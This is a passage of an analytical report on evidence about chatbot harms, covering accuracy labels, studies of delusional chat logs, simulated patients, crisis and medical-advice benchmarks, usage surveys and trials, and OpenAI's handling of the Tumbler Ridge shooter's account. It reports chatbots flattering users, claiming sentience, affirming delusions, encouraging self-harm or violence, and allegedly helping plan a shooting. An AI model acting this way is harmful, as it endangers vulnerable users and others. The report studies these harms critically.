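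The experiment does not explain why, but Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI despite the evidence. The sums of money were also small, so some people may have preferred to do the tasks themselves. For safety, though, it matters more that people with full disclosure nearly always avoided the bad systems, because trusting a bad chatbot may lead to harm, while ignoring a good one means missing a benefit.

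### What accuracy labels can and cannot show about safety

A high accuracy score is more informative when bad products are rare. Let b be the share of systems that are bad and h the share of bad systems that score highly anyway. If every good system scores highly, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is:

(1 − b) / (1 − b + bh)

In the experiment, h, the chance that a bad system gets a high score, was one third. A system with a high score therefore had an 87.5% chance of being good when three in ten systems were bad, 67% when six were, and only 25% when nine were. Participants knew h, but real customers do not, and it can rise as developers learn to train their models for a well-known test. If every bad system gets a high score, the label does not help customers tell good systems from bad ones.

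A more accurate chatbot can also be less safe. Suppose one chatbot answers 96% of medication questions correctly and recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers, while a second answers 98% correctly but recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000. The second would score higher on an accuracy label despite giving 100 times as many dangerous answers, because average accuracy counts a misspelt brand name and a fatal dose as one mistake each.

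A chatbot can pose risks without giving wrong answers, for example by making a lonely person more dependent on it. Erlei and colleagues did not measure safety, which they warn is harder to quantify than accuracy. They think users might underestimate such risks even with full disclosure.

Bad systems were also much easier to recognise in the experiment than in real life. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions does far worse than a coin toss, and participants found out immediately whether each answer was correct. A real chatbot with a serious fault may be right almost as often as its competitors and fail only in rare conversations, and its users may never learn that it failed. People learned so little from 30 rounds of clear feedback that they will probably learn even less from ordinary use.

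Accuracy labels are still useful for tasks where accuracy is the main concern, such as translation or tax questions. A safety label would need different information. It could state how many severe failures the provider expects per 100,000 conversations, which users are most at risk, and which version of the product the figure covers. Erlei and colleagues recommend showing such information where people make their decisions instead of in a separate document. A chatbot could, for example, show the figure for medical answers when someone asks a medical question.

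### Could users inform themselves?

Perhaps users do not need providers to disclose anything, because they can read reviews, follow the news and try several chatbots. Not everyone has to do this, because if a knowledgeable minority avoids bad products, companies have to improve them for everyone. This works well for things reviewers can see, such as price and writing style, and coders soon find out which model writes better code. Users also noticed the faults in Claude in August 2025 before Anthropic had worked out what was wrong.

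Reviewers can easily miss rare failures. If 200 reviewers each have 50 conversations with a chatbot, or 10,000 in total, there is a 37% chance that none of them sees a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. If one reviewer does see it, they can't easily tell whether it is common or rare. Ordinary customer reviews mainly show whether people liked the product, and people often like a chatbot that flatters them.

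A good investigative journalist can reveal that a chatbot contributed to a death and force the company to respond, but without the company's data they cannot work out how often this happens. Much everyday coverage also lacks detail. For example, a local news report on the Ohio emergency call centre's translation service suggested that fear of language barriers "may soon be a thing of the past". Court and colleagues found no press coverage that listed the service's 55 languages, which left out some of the county's most common ones. Readers could also easily miss that messages in non-Latin scripts worked only for AT&T customers. The local news report presented the service as a replacement for interpreters, although the centre still prefers voice calls and provides human interpreters for them.

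Rival providers have the skill to find each other's faults and a motive to publicise them, but a company that attacks a competitor's safety record invites scrutiny of its own, and the public may conclude that all chatbots are dangerous. Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's answer is sensible and will catch some errors. It will miss others because companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models can make the same mistakes.

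Independent testers will usually need money from governments, charities or the industry itself, because selling the results is difficult. Autor points out that any number of people can use a piece of information without using it up, and that it is hard to let customers sample it without giving it away. A magazine that spends a large sum on 30,000 test conversations cannot stop other outlets from reporting the result the next day.

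Professional buyers do not always have the information they need either. The Ohio centre serves a city of 900,000 people and received about 670,000 calls in 2024, yet it adopted the translation service without any evaluation data. The state had detailed rules for buying and using AI, but the city had no equivalent for its own departments. Court and colleagues describe the staff as generous with their time and willing to discuss the risks. The staff lacked expert support and a clear list of figures to demand from the supplier, such as the error rate for Nepali as people in the city write it in text messages.

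## Evidence that chatbots harm the people who use them

Some of the figures an informed buyer would ask for do not exist. Researchers have shown that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies, and they know of people who came to serious harm while using one. They know much less about how often a dangerous reply leads to harm.

For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), Diel, Torous and colleagues searched five databases and kept 119 of the 3,137 papers they found. The general papers on these harms named 22 kinds, but Diel and colleagues call this literature speculative because it rarely shows how often a harm occurs or how badly it affects people. In 18 of the 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, researchers sent invented messages to a chatbot and graded the replies. Six of the seven papers on "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions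 linked to chatbot use, contained no new data.

The review excluded papers on benefits and did not assess the quality of the studies it included, so its long list of harms is not evidence that chatbots do more harm than good.

### Individual cases

In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told her parents that she was anxious and sleeping badly. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT rather than to her parents, best friend or therapist. She later died by suicide. Newspapers have also covered the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users whose delusions did not lead to a death.

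Such cases can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. A chatbot could answer every message kindly and still do harm if a person confided in it instead of telling someone who could step in. But a single case can't show what would have happened otherwise. Without ChatGPT, Rottenberg might have confided in her therapist, or she might have kept more to herself.

Medical records are a less selective source than the news. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) cites a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That figure depends on patients mentioning the chatbot and psychiatrists writing it down. Chung (2026) studied harms reported in the media and concludes that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring can show whether those reports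 match real clinical risks.

Chatbots also seem to have helped some people. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases from news outlets and social media. ChatGPT reportedly helped to identify a boy's spinal cord disorder and sent a man with a dangerous muscle condition to the emergency department. It also reportedly reassured an elderly man who was having a brief stroke-like attack, which delayed his care. Nobody can tell from such stories whether help or harm is more common.

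### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore and colleagues went beyond short case reports by reading the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of the participants came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

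The team drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model then applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers also checked every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and threw out 12 of the 81 marked suicidal and 51 of the 133 marked violent.

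About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot presented itself as sentient, and in 37.5% it told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or strong friendship with it.

The best-known finding is that most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The paper gives the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another, perhaps because one figure pools all messages and the other averages across users. Both figures are hard to interpret because the category includes summarising what the user has just said to show understanding, which good listeners also do. These summaries accounted for 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The claims of grand significance are better evidence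 of a problem.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. The paper gives conflicting rates for the 82 messages with violent thoughts. The chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases according to the introduction and a figure, but in 17% according to the main text. The figure gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the main text may give that share by mistake.

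After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. Chatbots may keep people talking by declaring affection, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to prompt such declarations. The logs are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The study shows in detail how a chatbot can join in a delusion over thousands of messages, but not how common this is, because the researchers chose people who reported harm and dropped logs without signs of delusion. They also didn't apply their codes to the chats of unharmed users, so readers can't tell how unusual most of the figures are.

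Many of the logs came from a model that OpenAI has since retired. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested whether newer chatbots behave better by having them continue 677 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had been through a delusional spiral. The newer models still showed behaviour typical of such spirals, but they were continuing conversations that an earlier chatbot had already steered, which is harder than starting afresh.

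### Simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically send someone with psychosis to a chatbot to see whether it makes them worse, so they simulate the patient. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to play the user and another to grade the chatbot's replies. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking agreement with a false belief or permission to do something risky. Nine chatbots talked to each simulated user three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

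The grader scored each chatbot from 1, for no concerning behaviour, to 10, for clearly harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. One Claude model had played the user and another had graded, so the researchers repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's test with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

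Chatbots gave the most concerning replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and far fewer to healthy simulated users. The problem tended to grow as the conversation went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that replies that are supportive in most settings become harmful when they reinforce a particular illness. For example, agreeing with someone's interpretation of events is often kind, but it can strengthen the beliefs of a person who sees hidden threats everywhere.

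They tested this by replacing the first clearly concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and letting the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning than in an unedited copy of the same conversation, by an average of 0.41 points on a ten-point scale. The effect is small, but it came from changing one message.

The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so the scores do not show how often chatbots fail with real patients. Some of the worsening over time is also to be expected when a user keeps trying to provoke a failure. The researchers tested the models through the API, which lacks the extra safeguards of the consumer apps. The grader's ratings of single exchanges correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, and two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41, so the grader was about as reliable as a clinician.

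*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots give enough help, as well as whether they avoid doing damage. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they revised a language model's draft list of things a good reply should do and assigned points to each item. A reply that earns 90 of 120 points scores 75%.

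The best of the 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians edited with the list in front of them scored 98.7%. Models rarely said anything harmful or preachy. They did much worse at calming the situation, where the median model met 46% of the weighted criteria.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), the *TIME* article that first reported the results, emphasised that chatbots spot distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Leaving out a step is a much milder failure than offering no help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% included some route to human help, such as a crisis line, although in some the chatbot mentioned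 it early and left it out of the final reply. The other 5.5% offered none, which comes to about 2% of the crises that the models fully recognised (35.3% × 5.5%).

This 2% excludes conversations in which the model missed the crisis or only partly recognised it, about a third of the total. Clinicians disagreed most about the criteria for recognising a crisis, partly because it was unclear whether a reply had to name the distress or could just respond to it.

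The overall scores also reward length. The leading model's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and a simple correction for length moved that model from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis may not want to read such a long reply. Rein and colleagues found only a weak link between a reply's score and clinicians' overall judgement of it.

One commercial model, unnamed in the paper's main text, returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was growing agitated but only 0.8% in conversations about planning a suicide. A test that checks only for harmful content would count every blank reply as safe.

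### Unsafe medical advice

In the autumn and winter of 2024, Draelos and colleagues put 222 health questions to four chatbots, using the same web pages as the public. The questions came from common internet searches, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Physicians judged all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a specialist would write, and unsafe if following any part of it could hurt the patient.

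| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The fourth chatbot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave problematic answers 27.5% of the time. Several chatbots recommended water for constipated or congested children without warning that it can kill a young baby. Gemini said that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal to infants. The most common fault was failing to ask a question that a doctor would have asked. For example, all four chatbots gave a problematic answer about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

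*npj Digital Medicine* published the study in February 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), more than a year after the team had collected the answers. The study is therefore poor evidence about today's models. Only one physician judged each question, so the study can't show how often a second physician would have agreed. The chatbots also got a single short question and no chance to follow up, though many people ask a chatbot just one question.

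Draelos and colleagues calculate that if people ask chatbots 43 million medical questions each month, an unsafe-answer rate of even 5% means more than two million unsafe answers. But they chose questions that ask for advice because these carry the most risk, so the rate for all medical questions is probably lower. Many people also ignore bad advice or check it with someone.

The study did not compare chatbots with doctors. The researchers believe doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time because they know the patient's history, but they acknowledge nobody has measured this. For someone who cannot get an appointment, the relevant comparison may be with a search engine or a relative.

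Two narrower studies suggest that the problem has not disappeared. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* examined 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes and classed 28 (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe. Only six of the 28 were major problems. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* found 16 potentially unsafe answers among 150 about mouth ulcers, five of which were minor problems. These studies covered different illnesses and set different standards, so comparing their rates with those from 2024 would not show whether chatbots have improved.

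### What OpenAI has counted

Providers can look for signs of distress among their real users. In October 2025 OpenAI published three estimates for ChatGPT:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide: explicit signs of possible planning or intent (users); explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
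| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Small percentages can still mean a lot of people. Diel and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users is more than a million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

OpenAI's figures come from software that looks for signs in text, not from diagnoses. False alarms can inflate the count, and the software misses people who never mention how they feel. No outsider has verified the estimates.

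A weekly figure does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to nearly 8% (0.15% × 52), if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time, but it published only the weekly figure.

The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will use ChatGPT. To detect an effect, researchers would need to know how many users would have been psychotic or suicidal without it.

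OpenAI also estimated that its October update made replies that fell short of its standards 65% less common in real conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80% less common in those where users showed emotional reliance. OpenAI did not say how common such replies had been, so readers can't work out how many remained.

A year later, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers that report and a test in which the system meant to warn parents did not do so. Anthropic estimates that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. This figure measures a kind of use, most of it presumably harmless, and unlike OpenAI's, it is not an estimate of distress.

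### Surveys of dependence and loneliness

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for mental health. The range is wide partly because some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots.

Estimates of emotional dependence vary even more. In one survey of 1,000 users that Diel and colleagues cite, 76% showed light to moderate dependence, about 500 times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment. The two figures measure different things. OpenAI looks for signs such as attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships or obligations. Researchers often adapt questionnaires about smartphone or internet addiction, and some of these do not distinguish people who rely on a chatbot for homework from people who feel unable to cope without it. Diel and colleagues found no questionnaire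 that anyone had checked against clinical assessments of emotional dependence on chatbots.

In surveys, people who depend on chatbots are consistently lonelier, more anxious and more depressed. Most of these surveys were given only once, so they cannot show whether the dependence or the distress came first. One study followed 3,843 adolescents over time. Those with more anxiety and depression at the start were more likely to depend on chatbots later, but dependence at the start did not predict worse mental health later. This suggests that some distressed teenagers turn to chatbots to escape their problems.

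A meta-analysis of 21 papers in the same review found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with an AI to lower well-being through less contact with people. Someone might start using a chatbot because of loneliness and then see friends less. But studies that follow people over time can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce or a lost job, that increases both loneliness and chatbot use.

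### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A randomised trial deals with such third causes by assigning people to groups by chance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

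By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely than at the start and spent slightly less time with other people. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused them.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence and more compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it does not come from the random assignment, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. People whose month was going badly may have chatted more.

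Because the trial assigned people at random, it can show whether using voice instead of text, or discussing different topics, affects users. The differences were small. Among people who chatted for the same length of time, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but these advantages shrank or disappeared at high levels of use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

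The expressive voice led people to chat for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Comparing people with equal chatting time therefore leaves out any harm the voice does by making people chat longer.

The participants were also not the people at greatest risk. Their average age was 40, about half had full-time jobs, and they started with little dependence on chatbots. They averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. By contrast, some of the people in the chat-log study exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

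A trial of this size would also miss rare, severe harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 would include fewer than one of them on average. Even if nobody in the trial had a psychotic episode, the true risk over four weeks could be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

The clearest experimental evidence of harm in Diel and colleagues' review is about learning. In several experiments, people who handed a mental task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks or remembered less. The evidence on critical thinking is mixed, and nobody has studied the long-term effects. Calculators may have a similar effect, which many adults will happily accept, but it matters more for students.

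### Evidence of benefit

Trials of chatbots built for therapy have found improvements. In one cited by Moore and colleagues, US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot, and their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This is better evidence of causation than the surveys provide, because participants were randomly assigned to the chatbot or the waiting list.

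A waiting list is a weak comparison, however, because people who get a new treatment expect to feel better, while people on the list know they are still waiting. The trial therefore shows that the chatbot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a therapist. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT would have worked as well, because therapy chatbots have a narrower purpose and trials usually have staff who watch for problems.

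*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app in which an AI coach talks with US college students about their mood and goals. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that students with the app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with those without it. The participants were students in general, not patients, so the study supports using such an app to keep people well but not to treat illness.

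Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In experiments that the same paper summarises, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an assistant designed for tasks. It reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and it helped mainly because people felt heard. In another study, exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen fellow participant helped more than texting a chatbot, but the pairs had first met briefly in person, which may explain some of the difference.

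Users often say that chatbots comfort them, and their reports should be weighed in the same way as reports of harm. They are good evidence of how people felt but weak evidence of what caused a recovery. People who feel better may credit the chatbot when they would have improved anyway, just as people who get worse may blame it. Users who had a good experience are also more likely to keep using the chatbot and fill in surveys about it.

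Blind comparisons avoid some of these problems. People recruited online struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots' replies as more empathetic. Clinical psychologists reviewing replies to people seeking support on Reddit found the chatbots' replies to be as empathetic as other users'. But a warm reply can still do harm. Some models in *DistressBench* scored above 85% on compassion but below 50% on calming the situation down.

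For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no professional help. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. A chatbot that is worse than a good therapist may therefore still do more good than harm, even if it harms some of its users.

### Why the cause is so hard to establish

The main difficulty is that distressed people are more likely to use chatbots for support, which can make chatbots look harmful even if they have no effect.

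Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people are already in distress. Of these, 40% use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else. Over the next year, 20% of the distressed people and 2% of the others get much worse, however much they use a chatbot. Of the 1,300 heavy users, 98 (7.5%) get much worse, compared with 282 (3.2%) of the other 8,700 people. Heavy users are more than twice as likely to get much worse, even though using a chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk in this example.

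The bias can also hide harm. If people who are becoming seriously ill stop using the chatbot or drop out of the study, the remaining heavy users will be healthier on average than the heavy users who started. Adjusting for distress at the start of the study helps only if researchers measure it well, and a questionnaire can easily miss early psychosis.

The research lacks a comparison group of people in similar distress who, by chance, did not use a chatbot or used a safer one. Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that may harm them, but they could recruit heavy users for a trial and ask a random half to stop for a month, with clinicians available to both groups. Such a trial could reveal benefits as well as harms, because some people who stop might lose a source of comfort.

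Effects also differ between people, and an average can hide this. If a chatbot slightly helps 99 people and badly harms one, a trial may find a small average benefit. Diel and colleagues found no trial designed to detect severe harm. Such a trial would have to be either very large or limited to people at high risk.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often with broken sleep and less human contact. A test of single replies would miss this, as would a study that looks at each conversation separately, such as Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations.

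Providers hold much of the data researchers would need to study these harms. They know which model and safeguards each account had on a given day, how long the person used the chatbot, and whether they used it late at night. Their A/B tests also create the comparison groups that outside studies lack, though someone would have to follow up with the participants later.

Providers have only part of the evidence. They lack hospital records and death certificates, and linking these to chat accounts would require users' consent and strict data protection. Providers may not have studied the evidence they do have. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages sent to ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues, who had to find their 19 participants largely through a support group and journalists,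 want companies to share anonymised records of suspected harm with independent researchers.

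## Harm to other people, and when a provider should report a user

Some messages that reach a provider's reviewers are about hurting another person. The provider may see signs of what the user intends, but the potential victim knows nothing about it. A better system card or warning label would not help the victim, who may never have used a chatbot. The victim's safety depends on whether the provider refuses to help the user, closes the account or tells someone.

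### What misuse reports count

OpenAI regularly publishes case studies of people it has caught misusing its models. Seven of the eight in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams or covert influence operations. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned romance scammers and people posing as law firms or US officials, among others. Some of the banned accounts had links to Chinese law enforcement, and one influence operation tried to smear Japan's first woman prime minister.

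OpenAI's investigators find such cases by using AI to help them search for abuse. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, quotes an earlier edition that described ten cases from three months of this work, including cyber espionage and fake job offers. Four of the ten probably originated in China. That share partly reflects where the investigators looked, so it is weak evidence about where most misuse comes from.

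Investigators also see only part of each operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders usually combine a chatbot with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. In a romance scam, for example, the chatbot's provider may see someone drafting a love letter, but only the dating site sees who receives it and only the bank sees the payment.

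The number of detected cases depends on both how many cases exist and what share of them investigators find. Ten detected cases imply 20 in total if investigators find half, but 1,000 if they find 1%. A company that hires more investigators may report more cases even while misuse is falling, and a company that never looks for misuse will report none. One "case" can also mean a single scammer or a large organisation with many accounts.

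A provider could roughly estimate the total number of cases by having two teams search the same traffic independently. Suppose one team finds 20 cases, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's cases, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 60. The true total will be higher if some offenders hide well enough to escape both teams. Neither team would find people who run a free model on their own computers.

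### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps between a message about violence and a report to the police:

1. Automated flag. Software scans what users write and how they behave, and compares some material with digital fingerprints of known harmful files.
2. Human review. Trained staff read the flagged exchange in context. They can dismiss it, decide that it breaks the rules or pass it on for closer review.
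3. Ban. For serious violations, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.
4. Investigation. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. Referral. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

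Human review matters because planned violence is rare, so most automated flags will be false alarms, as with the crisis classifier discussed earlier.

A ban lets the user know that OpenAI has noticed them but, unlike a referral, does not alert anyone else. It also stops OpenAI from seeing what the user does next, unless the company recognises them when they come back. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and in April it announced a similar "trusted contact" feature for adults, but both are mainly meant to protect the user.

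OpenAI does not publish how often it refers users to the police over feared violence, so outsiders can't tell whether it does so five times a year or five thousand. Its *Trust & transparency* page does list 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting feared violence.

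### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not contact the police, because OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

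The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw signs of an imminent risk and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Next Web credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then passed the account to the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* quotes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirming that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

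OpenAI has not described its threshold for reporting users consistently. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes an early company statement referring to a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter uses "credible *and* imminent". A credible plan for an attack next year would meet the first test but fail the second. The difference may just be careless wording, but reviewers deciding whether to call the police need to know which test applies.

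### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

She also writes that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work started before the shooting. She does not say in the letter whether anyone reviewed accounts banned under the old criteria. If the new criteria were in force by the winter, such a review might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in time. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting has good reason to recheck its most worrying old cases, since it has the records and staff have already read them.

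The letter promises a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated systems are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

Canada's government wants to go beyond voluntary promises. Karadeglija (2026) reported in September that Prime Minister Mark Carney expected Parliament to take up AI safety that autumn (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). It was unclear whether he meant a digital safety bill his party had already proposed or a new one.

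### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The plaintiffs include victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the British Columbia government (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

The plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI recognised the danger and failed to report it. They say its own investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that 30 complaints filed in September further allege that officials responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. One complaint attributes the decision to global affairs chief Chris Lehane or someone under him, "on information and belief", meaning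 the plaintiff believes this but does not claim to know it first-hand. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played any part.

British Columbia's lawsuit claims a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That depends on what the police would have done in June 2025 and whether their action would still have made a difference eight months later. The province also had trouble getting evidence. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's conversations.

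On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the chat logs. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep them sealed. The parties could still ask to keep conversations about weapons and explosives sealed. The ruling concerned public access, and the judge wrote only that ChatGPT had "allegedly" responded to requests for violent fantasies.

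Filings released the following week quote the chats. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that an amended lawsuit alleges ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar make a gun part and wrote elaborate mass shooting scenarios. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) goes further, saying the documents show the chatbot encouraging and helping with the attack. The quotations are much better evidence than earlier reports from unnamed sources, but the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote.

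The chats raise two separate questions. One is whether ChatGPT should have given those replies, which would matter even if nobody at OpenAI had read them. The other is whether staff should have called the police in June 2025, which depends only on the messages they could see at the time. Anything Van Rootselaar wrote later on the second account can't show that the June decision was wrong, but it may show that OpenAI's systems for detecting violence and users who return failed.

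In its defence, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games, and that the company had no legal duty to warn the police.

Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, separate from the state's consumer-protection lawsuit. Bond reports that the accused gunman "allegedly consulted ChatGPT for advice". Opening an investigation does not establish that any such advice contributed to the shooting.

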